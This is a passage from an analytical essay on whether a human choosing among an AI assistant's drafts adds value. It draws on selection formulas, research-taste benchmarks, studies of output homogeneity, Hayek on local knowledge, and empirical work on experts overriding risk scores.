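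The method needs the right values. In a further test, missing a disease was the worse error, but Shah and colleagues chose cases for review as if both kinds of error were equally bad. With up to a fifth of the images under review, none of the chosen cases were ones they would have picked using the correct values, and the results were worse. Errors in the estimated probabilities also matter. In simulations, a moderate shift could make a quarter to a half of the worthless reviews look valuable.

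Boundary regret is also an upper limit on what a choice can add, since a reviewer may be tired or the system may not use her answer well. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) calculates a similar upper bound that holds however the person decides. Both calculations take the decision problem as given, and Shah and colleagues assume a fixed list of actions. For the designer, that list is the three drafts and the option to send nothing. If the phone call prompts her to write a fourth letter, asking for full payment because the photographs arrived ten days late, the gain may be larger than any figure calculated from that list.

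## The editor choosing among strong drafts

A magazine editor has one page left to fill and four finished essays by good writers, any of which she could print. Her choice still matters, because hundreds of choices like it make her magazine different from its rivals. Likewise, the designer's choice among her assistant's letters may matter even if training has made them all good.

The editor's choice matters because the essays differ in something she cares about and she can see the difference. But if premise 2 holds and the selector judges by the standard used in training, then training has already selected an AI proposer's drafts for the quality the selector is looking for.

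So the analogy holds only if premise 2 is at least partly false. An editor may value the same qualities as the training judges but weigh them differently, preferring a risky essay to a polished one. She may also care about things those judges never saw, such as whether last month's issue ran a similar piece. Judges comparing two essays for an unknown reader can't reward one for suiting a particular issue of her magazine.

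### The gain from picking the best of n

A standard formula gives the expected gain from picking the best of n drafts, compared with taking one at random:

gain = ρ × σ × m(n)

Here ρ is the correlation between the editor's ratings and the drafts' true quality, and σ is the standard deviation of quality among the drafts. m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.85 for three drafts, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

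The highest-rated of the editor's four drafts is, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the mean of her ratings. If her ratings have a 0.5 correlation with quality, that draft's quality is, on average, only half as many standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by σ, the standard deviation of quality, converts this lead into units of quality. The formula assumes that ratings and quality follow bell curves.

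With a correlation of 0.5, a spread of 1 and four drafts, the gain is 0.51. If training brings the drafts close to the same standard, so that the spread falls to 0.2, the gain falls to 0.10. Offering ten drafts instead of four would raise it only to 0.15.

Even 0.10 is probably too high, because small differences are harder to see. Suppose her ratings are true quality plus a fixed amount of random error. Then shrinking the spread from 1 to 0.2 also lowers the correlation between her ratings and true quality from 0.5 to about 0.11, and the gain drops to 0.02.

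These figures compare her with someone who picks at random, but an assistant that sends its own top-scoring draft is harder to beat. If its scores and her ratings both have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, choosing by her ratings instead of its scores gains nothing. If their errors are independent, the best average of the two has a correlation of 0.63 with quality. With four drafts and a spread of 1, using that average adds about 0.14 to the average quality of the chosen draft. But if her ratings mostly repeat the scores, with a correlation of 0.8, using both adds only about 0.03.

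The editor's pick keeps most of its value if the drafts still vary in qualities that training didn't reward. Suppose half the variance in quality comes from qualities the training judges rewarded, such as clarity, and half from qualities they never saw, such as how well an essay suits the issue. If training cuts the spread in the first half to a fifth and leaves the second unchanged, the overall spread falls only from 1 to 0.72. If the editor's judgments still have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, she gains 0.37 by choosing among four drafts. However, training could make drafts more alike even in qualities that nobody rewarded.

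### How alike the drafts are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of many language models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models gave exactly the same one.

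Some of that similarity comes from answering the same question. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that took clearly different approaches to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same request did so two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, but nobody had measured how alike people's answers would be.

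In a new sample of 750 answers from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found the river metaphor in about 80%, along with many rarer comparisons, including a glacier and a pickpocket. Many of the rarest appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once. Rewording the request also helped. Across twelve topics, the strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. An editor choosing among three drafts may therefore find the river in all of them, even when the model can produce other metaphors.

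Neither paper isolates the effect of training on preferences. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) comes closer. It follows Olmo 3, a family of small open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, and compares 16 answers to each request on 15 kinds of task. In one version of the model, learning to imitate example answers removed 62% of the original variety in meaning, and the preference stage removed another 4%. In another version, the figures were 38% and 23%. Preference training made answers more alike, but imitation had a larger effect. Some of the preferences came from an AI judge, so the result is only indirect evidence about human approval.

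Creative writing was the closest task to the editor's situation. The average difference in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to about 0.20, while an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. The editor would therefore receive better but more similar stories. If the spread in quality fell in the same proportion, the gain from her choice would also fall by about 63%.

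It may not fall that far, because similarity in meaning is a poor guide to differences in value. Two letters to the designer's client could match in every sentence except one that concedes she broke the contract. Some of the lost variety would also have been useless to an editor. Karouzos and colleagues found that on one set of programming tasks, only 38% of the drop in variety came from correct answers becoming more alike. The rest came from the models making fewer mistakes, which left fewer distinct wrong answers.

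*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of research judgment, shows the spread in quality more directly. Experienced AI safety researchers judged research proposals written by an AI model. The proposals had already been heavily selected. For each research question, the model wrote 80 proposals, and AI graders cut them to 20. An AI agent then chose three, with some human feedback, and rewrote each one ten times, and an AI judge kept the best version.

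The researchers still gave the proposals very different scores. On a scale where 1 meant a typical AI idea and 5 an idea worthy of a full-time researcher, they gave 145 ones, 379 twos, 397 threes, 130 fours and 20 fives. The standard deviation is about 0.9 points, so the researchers did not judge the proposals equally good, even though AI graders had already selected them. The spread in true quality must be smaller, because part of the 0.9 comes from researchers disagreeing about the same proposal.

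### How well people choose among ideas

Working alone, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their ratings in pairs and revise them. Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49% afterwards. But when a researcher felt strongly confident after a discussion, the agreement rate was 68%.

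These rates give a rough idea of ρ. If each researcher's rating is a shared standard plus independent error, 53% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.3 with that standard, and 68% implies about 0.7. For four drafts with a spread of 1, the gain from a pick would be about 0.3 at the lower correlation and 0.75 at the higher. This suggests that an editor gains less than half as much from a quick solo pick as from one she is sure of after discussion.

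The reasons for disagreement matter for premise 2. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 21%, the two weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. A system trained on both researchers' ratings would learn a weighting somewhere between theirs, so each would have a reason to depart from its choice. In another 23%, they disagreed about factual questions, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings. At least one of them was probably wrong, but an outside observer couldn't yet tell which.

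People can also agree and be wrong. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, describes two earlier studies in which expert reviewers rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than human ones. When researchers carried out the ideas, the AI's advantage disappeared. Similarly, an essay can look exciting to an editor as a pitch but turn out no better than the others once written.

### How well models choose

Developers increasingly aim at the editor's own standard. Anthropic described its Claude Opus 4.7 model as more "tasteful", and a spokesperson told Axios in *AI's taste test* (2026) that its outputs were closer to "what an experienced practitioner in that domain would consider great work". Success would bring premise 2 closer to true, but this particular editor's standard would still differ from that of experienced practitioners in general. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 people's opinions on each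 answer or pair of answers and found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well where people's tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

Some AI judges barely distinguish sound research proposals from unsound ones. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' judgments of soundness with those of experts. LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model that is old by now, passed every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound ones but passed only 74.4% of the sound ones.

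Kanke tested much newer models on their own ideas. Six models each read recent papers on language processing, proposed five cheap experiments per paper and ranked them. Separate AI agents then tried to carry out every experiment. The models' first choices matched the AI auditors' favorites more often than random picks would have, but there was no clear evidence that they did better than the experiments the models had written down first. If a proposer is this weak at ranking its own drafts, a selector has room to improve on its first choice. Because the auditors were also AI models, though, the study can't show whether a person would have chosen better.

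*TASTE* compares models with people. Baig and colleagues built its final test from 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who was strongly confident after discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model clearly beat chance.

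Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared one. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

The humans' lead over the models, 77% to 60%, is less general than it looks. The test includes only pairs where a person was sure and the gap was wide, and human agreement across all pairs was close to chance. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so the test measured in large part how well the models matched one person's taste. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had tried very hard, since people spent about ten minutes per proposal and the models wrote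 little and couldn't search the web. Still, the redundancy argument depends on a system that can predict an expert's choices, and in this test other experts did that better than any model.

### Why another test favored the model

Two months later, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reported the opposite result in *TasteVal*, on what sounds like the same skill. They tested models and humans on eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model or human designed an experiment, a fixed AI coding agent ran it, and the model or human read the results before designing the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialized chip.

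Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and took the best human attempt at each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts, so it could match an expert's final score with less than half the computing time. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. An average attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The contrast with *TASTE* can't be due only to newer models. Claude Opus 5 didn't clearly beat chance on *TASTE*, yet it was about as efficient as the best experts on four of the *TasteVal* problems (1.12 times their efficiency).

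*TasteVal* measures how well the finished product performs, so a model can be right even if every expert would have advised against its experiment. *TASTE* instead measures whether a judge agrees with a researcher about work that nobody has done. *TasteVal* also gives the model a score after each experiment, and the model can recover from a poor choice in the next round. A judge in *TASTE* chooses once and never learns how the work would have turned out.

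*TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which is a large part of what *TASTE* covers. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, calls this choice strategic taste and the choice of how to approach the problem tactical taste. An editor deciding which essay to publish is using strategic taste.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the scores matter by hiding them, along with the scoring method, on four of the problems. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only four problems, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the scores visible. Still, the drop fits the idea that the models' advantage depends on a clear measure of success. The models were also worse than the experts at telling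 a real improvement from luck. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

Parts of the designer's choice resemble each test. She can measure whether a firm letter brings in money faster than an apology, and an assistant that had seen thousands of letters and payments could well judge that better than she can. But whether this client is worth a discount to keep depends on what sort of business she wants to run, and nobody can score the assistant on that after each letter.

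Neither test measured what she would add by choosing. In *TASTE*, people judged a model's shortlist, but nobody carried out the proposals to see whether the preferred ones were better. *TasteVal* measured results, but the experts designed their own experiments without AI help. The case for her pick would be stronger if researchers had let experts choose from a model's shortlist, carried out both the experts' choice and the model's, and found that the experts' did better.

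### What an editor does besides picking

Besides choosing among drafts, a working editor commissions essays, rewrites weak passages and asks authors where their figures came from. The gain formula covers none of this other work, because under it she can never end up with anything better than the best draft she already has.

The power to revise also changes which draft she should choose. *TASTE* instructed researchers not to mark a proposal down for using the wrong model or dataset, because someone could fix that later. An editor can take the essay with the best idea and repair its clumsy ending. Someone who must send a letter unchanged may do better with a duller draft that has no serious fault.

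If the designer could ask the assistant why it wrote in the apology that she had missed an agreed deadline, she might learn that it had treated a provisional date as a contractual one. She would then know to distrust the other two drafts as well, which she couldn't have learned by comparing them. Many approval screens offer no way to ask, and some don't let the user request new options either.

AI systems can do this kind of work too. In *TasteVal*, the models commissioned each new experiment after reading the results of the last, and they could ask an assistant how the work was going. The best models beat the experts in this setting.

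## Knowledge of the situation that only the chooser has

The designer may want exactly what her assistant predicts she wants and still be right to reject its best draft, because she knows something about today's case that the assistant doesn't. Her taste may be ordinary, and most people who knew what she knows would make the same choice, whereas an editor with unusual taste would choose differently from other people even if they all had the same facts. Her case against the redundancy argument therefore depends only on rejecting premise 3.

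### Three kinds of private knowledge

Some facts have never been recorded, such as the designer's promise to an old client over coffee yesterday that she would keep next week free for him. Other facts are recorded where the assistant can't look, such as in a paper contract or a message in an app she hasn't connected. She also has tacit knowledge, which she can act on but can't put into words. For example, after ten years in business she can often tell from a client's voice that he is embarrassed rather than angry.

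An AI system has to get each kind of knowledge in a different way. If a fact is on record elsewhere, connecting the right account gives the system access to it. If the fact isn't recorded, someone has to state it before any system can use it. Tacit knowledge is harder to get because the chooser can't state it, though it may show in what she picks.

### Where the idea comes from

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked whether one central authority could plan an economy as well as many separate people. He accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But he argued that "practically every individual has some advantage over all others" in knowing the circumstances of a particular time and place. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by using space on half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows of temporary opportunities.

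Hayek argued that a planner can't simply collect this knowledge, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may affect which decision is right. Circumstances also keep changing, so people have to act promptly on what they know instead of reporting it to a central board and waiting for orders. He concluded that the planner must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

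A reward model has the same weakness as the planner's statistics, because it averages over circumstances that the judges never saw. But Hayek also thought that the man on the spot needs information from elsewhere, which prices give him in condensed form. If a source of tin disappears, users see the price rise and use less, without having to know why. A good menu could similarly condense for the designer what has worked with thousands of other clients.

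The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula predicts well whether a certain man will go to the cinema, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore its prediction. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula may not include any. Meehl mostly argued for using formulas and meant this as an exception.

Meehl's formula had no input for a broken leg, but a language model can be given that fact in plain words and will then predict that the man stays home. The remaining problem is getting the fact to the model.

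### The best draft for nearly everyone

On Thursday, a new client asks the designer whether she can start a job on Monday. Her calendar for next week is empty. In its top draft, the assistant accepts the job, and in its second draft, it offers to start a week later. If she is free next week, accepting is worth $800 and offering the later start is worth $600, because some clients won't wait. If she has already promised the week to another client, accepting loses her $2,000, because that client leaves, while offering the later start is still worth $600.

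Suppose one in a hundred designers with this email and an empty calendar has made such a promise. Accepting is then worth 0.99 × $800 − 0.01 × $2,000 = $772 on average, so the assistant is right to rank it first, and judges who saw only the email and the calendar would be right to approve of it. But for the designer who made the promise yesterday, accepting is $2,600 worse than the later start. If asking lets her switch to the later start, and the other 99 accept as before, it gains $26 per email on average.

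Training on more choices by other people won't help her, because the assistant can't tell her apart from the other ninety-nine designers. A million more examples would only give a more precise estimate of the share who have made a promise, which is now put at 1%, and accepting remains the best single answer until that share passes about 7%. If the true share were 10%, the assistant would offer everyone the later start, which would be right for her but wrong for the nine in ten who are free.

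*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this formally. Situations that look the same to a machine form a category, and the machine must act the same way in all of them. One of the paper's examples is a shopping agent that works out the highest price worth paying. Suppose half the shoppers in a category need a coat by Friday and should pay up to $300, while the other half can wait and should pay no more than $200. The model penalizes the square of each error, so the best single limit is $250, which is $50 off for every shopper. A larger sample would still give $250, because the agent can set different limits only if it has new information about the individual shopper.

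More training can help if the cases only seem identical. For example, designers who have promised a week away might reply to new clients more slowly, and a system with enough examples could learn that pattern. The promise would then no longer be fully private, because the data would contain evidence of it.

Private knowledge also doesn't mean that a person must review everything. Greenwood and colleagues describe travelers who never use a booking agent for business trips, because the right flight depends on their itinerary and their employer's rules, but do use one for personal trips. They know in advance which trips require information the agent lacks. The designer can't sort her emails in advance, because she doesn't know which ones her promise affects until she reads them.

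### Telling the system instead

She could type "I've promised next week to someone else" and let the assistant choose. Once it has that fact, premise 3 may hold again, and the assistant might weigh the promise better than she would.

She has to realize the fact is worth mentioning. She knows thousands of things about her clients, and most of them will never affect a letter. The promise became relevant when a new client asked her to start on Monday, and she may remember it only when she reads in a draft that she can start then. A list written in advance would either omit the promise or be too long to write. Greenwood and colleagues similarly assume that their shopper can tell the agent some of her preferences but not all their subtleties.

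The assistant can also ask. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes ChatGPT's new memory system, gives the example of a user planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. ChatGPT drafts a three-day plan using what it has stored about the user's love of wildlife photography and need for strong air conditioning, then asks for the exact dates and whether the hotel is fixed. Any travel agent would ask the same questions. It is much harder to think of asking about a promise made over coffee, because nothing in the email or the calendar hints at it. A general question, such as "Is there any reason you couldn't start on Monday?", might bring up the promise, but answering it takes her about as long as reading the draft.

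This is a good reason to show her the draft before it goes out, but a weaker reason to let her make the final choice, since she could read the draft, mention the promise and leave the rest to the assistant. Her choice matters more when what she knows is hard to put into words. She can choose the warmer letter because of how the client sounded, without having to explain what she heard.

The information shown beside the draft may affect whether she remembers. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) argue that a recommended action alone may not let people make good use of their private information, and propose that software instead highlight the few facts that matter most in each case. For the designer, a line reading "Assumes you are free all next week" might work better than a polished letter. In a simulation using data on about 1,500 homes,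 highlighting up to ten facts chosen separately for each home cut the loss from bad estimates by more than half, compared with always showing the same facts. The simulation used a mathematical model of a reader, and the main version of that model has no private knowledge, so the result is better evidence that tailoring the facts helps than that it brings out what only the reader knows.

### More data against better questions

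In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) prove that, under certain assumptions, a person who asks exactly the right questions can still do worse than a system that has more data. In their model, a set of yes-or-no facts about a patient determines how ill he is. A doctor and an algorithm both have the standard facts, such as his test results. The algorithm also has a large share of the nonstandard facts, such as his sleep patterns or finances, but the same ones for every patient. The doctor gets a smaller share but can learn different facts about each patient through conversation.

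Iakovlev and Liang assume, in the doctor's favor, that this conversation brings out whichever facts leave the patient best off. They define the value of context as the patient's gain from those facts over an evaluation that uses only the standard ones.

The first theorem has two main assumptions. The patient has no idea which nonstandard facts matter or in which direction, and his condition doesn't become more predictable as the number of facts grows. Under these assumptions, the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of facts increases.

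A longer list gives the doctor more sets of facts to choose from, but each set also leaves more facts unknown. Suppose there are 20 nonstandard facts and she can learn up to two of them, which gives her 211 possible sets, including the empty one. After she learns two facts, 18 remain unknown, so her estimate averages over 2^18, or 262,144, possible kinds of patient. If severity varies independently from one kind to the next, the standard deviation of this average is 1/512 of the standard deviation of severity. The most favorable of the 211 estimates would typically exceed the overall average by no more than about half a percent of severity's standard deviation.

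Iakovlev and Liang prove that the expected gain vanishes even for the patient who benefits most. Under their assumptions, this rules out the reply that context matters little on average but a great deal to a few people.

Their second theorem compares the two evaluators. If the patient benefits from accuracy, he should prefer the algorithm once n, the number of facts, is large enough. Fourteen facts are enough when the doctor sees 10% of them and the algorithm sees 90%, given a mild condition on the patient's payoffs. The model rounds down, so the doctor then learns one well-chosen fact and the algorithm has twelve fixed ones.

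The preference reverses for someone who is worse off when evaluations are more accurate. For example, a risk-averse worker whose pay equals the evaluator's estimate of his ability does better with the less informed human, because the human's estimates vary less. Context can also keep its value if only a few facts matter and all of them can come up in conversation, as when a job candidate's ability depends on ten things that he can mention in an interview.

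Context can also matter when the person already knows which facts are important. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster and knows that this raises his risk of thyroid disease. The designer is in a similar position. She knows that a promised week is a reason not to accept, so she isn't looking through thousands of facts with no idea what they mean.

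Iakovlev and Liang also leave out the case where the human has information the algorithm can't get, for instance because of privacy rules. The designer is in this situation as long as nobody has recorded her promise. Their theorem also assumes that the doctor and the algorithm work separately, whereas the designer sees the assistant's proposal before adding what she knows.

The theorem does count against the broader belief that personal attention to a case is generally better than more data. A reviewer who has no particular fact in mind but hopes to find something unusual is much like the doctor in the model. The algorithm in the model is more limited than a current assistant, because a patient can't add to its fixed list of inputs. ChatGPT accepts any fact a user types and can ask follow-up questions, so it can combine more data with a tailored conversation.

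### What memory and account access leave

Assistants can now use much more of what their users know. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which it relied on strong cues to save, such as a request to remember something. The system described in OpenAI's *Dreaming* draws on many past conversations in the background and revises its notes as time passes. For example, after a trip, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to a note that the user went. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reported the system's release in early June.

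AI systems' access to users' accounts has also grown. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's default model can use past chats, uploaded files and a connected Gmail account. Since August, some subscribers have been able to set ChatGPT to start work when a new email or Slack message arrives, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. OpenAI's dots start with context from ChatGPT's memory. They can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2.

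Google's assistant Gemini has similar access. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists emails, calendars, files, photos, contacts, payment details and location among the data Gemini can use, along with insights about the user's relationships. Stein (2026) announced in late November, in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*, that users can also connect Google Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app to Google's AI search.

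All this mainly reduces the number of recorded facts that an assistant can't access. If the old client had confirmed the promise by email, an assistant with access to the account could find the message and offer the new client a later start. Some records will stay inaccessible because they belong to an employer or client who doesn't allow sharing, or because the user prefers not to share them. Axios notes that not everyone wants a chatbot with persistent memory, and that users can delete memories or hold temporary chats that don't use them. Even an assistant with full access has to search in the right place.

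Unrecorded facts become available only if people record more of their lives. Google's list includes Meet, its video-calling service, so a promise made on a call might leave a record, but one made over coffee leaves none until someone writes it down. The designer might add the promise to her calendar on Friday, a day after the new client wrote. Hayek worried about this kind of delay, which here lasts only hours.

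Only some tacit knowledge is exclusive to the chooser. OpenAI says that a dot learns its user's preferences and ways of thinking as they work together, so it could pick up habits that the designer has never put into words, such as always softening a first sentence. It couldn't pick up what she heard in a client's voice on a call that it had no access to. With a recording, a system might interpret his voice as well as she does. Some of what looks like tacit skill may therefore be knowledge of facts that weren't recorded.

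The gap between what the user and the assistant know also depends on the task. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Nearly everything the dot needs is in a receipt or on the store's website, and the user can add little beyond an unusual fact, such as having already claimed the refund in person. The designer's letters depend much more on conversations that nobody recorded. Companies choose examples in which their products do well, so such examples are weak evidence of how often an assistant still lacks a fact that matters.

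If better access cut the share of designers with a hidden promise from one in a hundred to one in five hundred, the average gain from asking would fall from $26 to $5.20 per email. That would still pay for a minute of her time, as long as she remembers the promise when she sees the draft.

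## Whether people use their own knowledge well

The designer could remember her promise every time and still make worse choices than her assistant. In the earlier example, switching to the later start when she has promised the week away gains $26 per email on average. Suppose she also puts off one in five of the clients she does have time for, because she vaguely feels busy. Each needless delay costs $200, so the habit costs her an average of $39.60 per email, and she would do better to let the assistant accept every job. She comes out ahead only if she puts off fewer than about 13% of the clients she is free to take.

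Researchers have studied both whether people have information an algorithm lacks and whether they use it to make better decisions. Most studies involve risk scores, which predict an outcome such as an injury or a missed court date. The models that produce these scores are trained on records of what happened, not on what people approved of, so the results apply only indirectly to an assistant trained to write drafts that people approve.

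### Telling knowledge from noise

An expert can predict less accurately than an algorithm and still have information the algorithm lacks. Suppose a patient's risk depends on two factors. The algorithm has precise data on the first and none on the second, while the doctor can observe both but judges each only roughly, as "high" or "low". Her predictions may be worse overall, but they still contain information about the second factor.

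Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use an example like this to introduce ExpertTest, a statistical test that looks for such information without asking who is more accurate. It needs a record of past cases with the algorithm's inputs, the expert's decisions and the outcomes. The steps are:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin, and if it lands heads, swap the expert's two decisions.
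3. Count the errors in the shuffled record.
4. Repeat many times, and see how often a shuffled record has as few errors as the real one.

Suppose two patients have the same inputs. A doctor hospitalizes the first, who then needs an emergency procedure, and sends home the second, who recovers. Swapping her decisions would make both wrong. If she were only guessing, she would be just as likely to hospitalize the wrong patient, so over many pairs the swaps would remove errors as often as they added them. If her real record contains fewer errors than nearly all the versions with randomly swapped decisions, she was probably using information that the inputs leave out.

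Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency room with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Physicians decided whom to hospitalize, and hospitalizing a patient counted as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment, returned within 30 days of being sent home, or died. The physicians hospitalized 86% of the patients and were right 55% of the time. A standard risk score based on nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure, was arguably more accurate. Hospitalizing everyone who scored above 1 would have raised accuracy to 60% and hospitalized 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with the physicians' 99%. Raising the cutoff to 7 would have increased accuracy to 79% but sent home 27% of the patients who needed care.

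The physicians still passed the test. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2, a split that is very unlikely to be luck. Swapping made no difference in the other 956, for instance because the physicians had hospitalized both patients. The physicians could talk to their patients and might have learned, for example, that someone was taking blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and which the score leaves out.

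So no algorithm limited to those nine inputs could capture everything the physicians knew. But an algorithm that also included blood thinner use might capture much more of it, and the work on boundary regret showed that extra information improves a decision only if it sometimes changes the best action. The test would also be hard to run on the designer's assistant, because it requires cases with nearly identical inputs and her clients' emails all differ.

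*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to decisions meant to change the outcome. In a trial at Georgia State University, some students received intensive advising, supported by software that flagged students at risk. Graduation rates rose by 7%. After each meeting, the advisors recorded which of 20 kinds of help they had given. Schechtman and colleagues paired students with similar records at enrollment, swapped the advisors' actions, and checked whether the actions then predicted the students' results less well. They looked for links with both good and bad results, because an advisor who notices trouble will often help students who go on to do badly.

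Five kinds of help passed. Working on a degree plan was associated with high grades, and recommending a schedule was associated with returning the next term. Correcting a schedule, discussing problems with progress toward the degree, and asking a student to make an appointment were all associated with lower grades. These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded actions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that 67% of actions were plausibly "expertly targeted", meaning that the action helped the student, that the advisor chose it because of a factor missing from the algorithm's data, and that the same factor made the action more helpful.

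The estimate doesn't prove expert targeting. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of actions and results can never establish it on their own, because different causes can produce the same figures. Students who received a recommended schedule may have returned because it suited them, because any sensible schedule would have helped, or because they already planned to return and had asked for one. The figure of two in three also includes every use of the five kinds of help, however well or badly the advisor chose it. Because the pairing used only records from enrollment, an advisor who just reacted to last term's grades could pass the test, even though software could read those grades too.

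The advisors' notes are more direct evidence of private knowledge. One advisor noted that a student had a health condition and needed classes close together to limit walking. However, the most common reason for asking students to make an appointment was that they had missed one or never booked one, which a calendar program could have detected.

### When the score helped and when people made it worse

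*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which people with private knowledge used a risk score well. The trial covered 4,681 children in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether each child would enter foster care within two years.

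Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. An index combining six hospital measures of possible harm also improved slightly, and the corresponding figure was just under 5%. The evidence for a benefit is reasonable but not overwhelming.

The teams didn't simply follow the score. When they could see it, they investigated about as many children as before, and no more of the high-scoring ones, but they seem to have chosen better. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the team couldn't see the score. The teams were also better at judging when to disagree with the score if they could see it. Among children with the highest score, 20, whom the team decided not to investigate, the later harm index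 was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average if the score was hidden from the team, but only 0.1 above if the team could see it.

The score summarized a family's history with the agency and left out the current allegation, which only the workers had heard. Before the trial, the workers practiced on examples in which the score and the allegation suggested different decisions, such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required them to investigate. Grimon and Mills suggest that leaving some information out of the score may have been important, partly because it reminded workers that their own diligence and expertise mattered. The score used the same inputs throughout the trial, so the results can't show whether a score that included the allegation would have done better or worse.

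The trial also had no group of families for whom the score alone determined whether the county investigated, because state law sometimes requires an investigation even when the score is low. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. When workers investigated a child whom this rule would have skipped, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. Although this assumption favored the rule, workers who had the score still did slightly better than the rule under realistic conditions, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. In one respect the comparison favored the workers, because the rule ignored what the caller had just reported.

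Bail judges did much worse with their discretion. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant before trial, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of what the paper calls misconduct, which is a missed court date or a new arrest.

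A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one because she releases more people. The study therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, it compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, Angelova and colleagues could estimate it from the results of judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk.

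On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by overriding the algorithm at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the information available to it in similar ways. They differed in how they used other information. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the algorithm's information alone, much as Goldberg had done with his psychologists. The weaker judges did worse than the model, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had, but the stronger judges did better, which suggests they were using relevant facts the model lacked.

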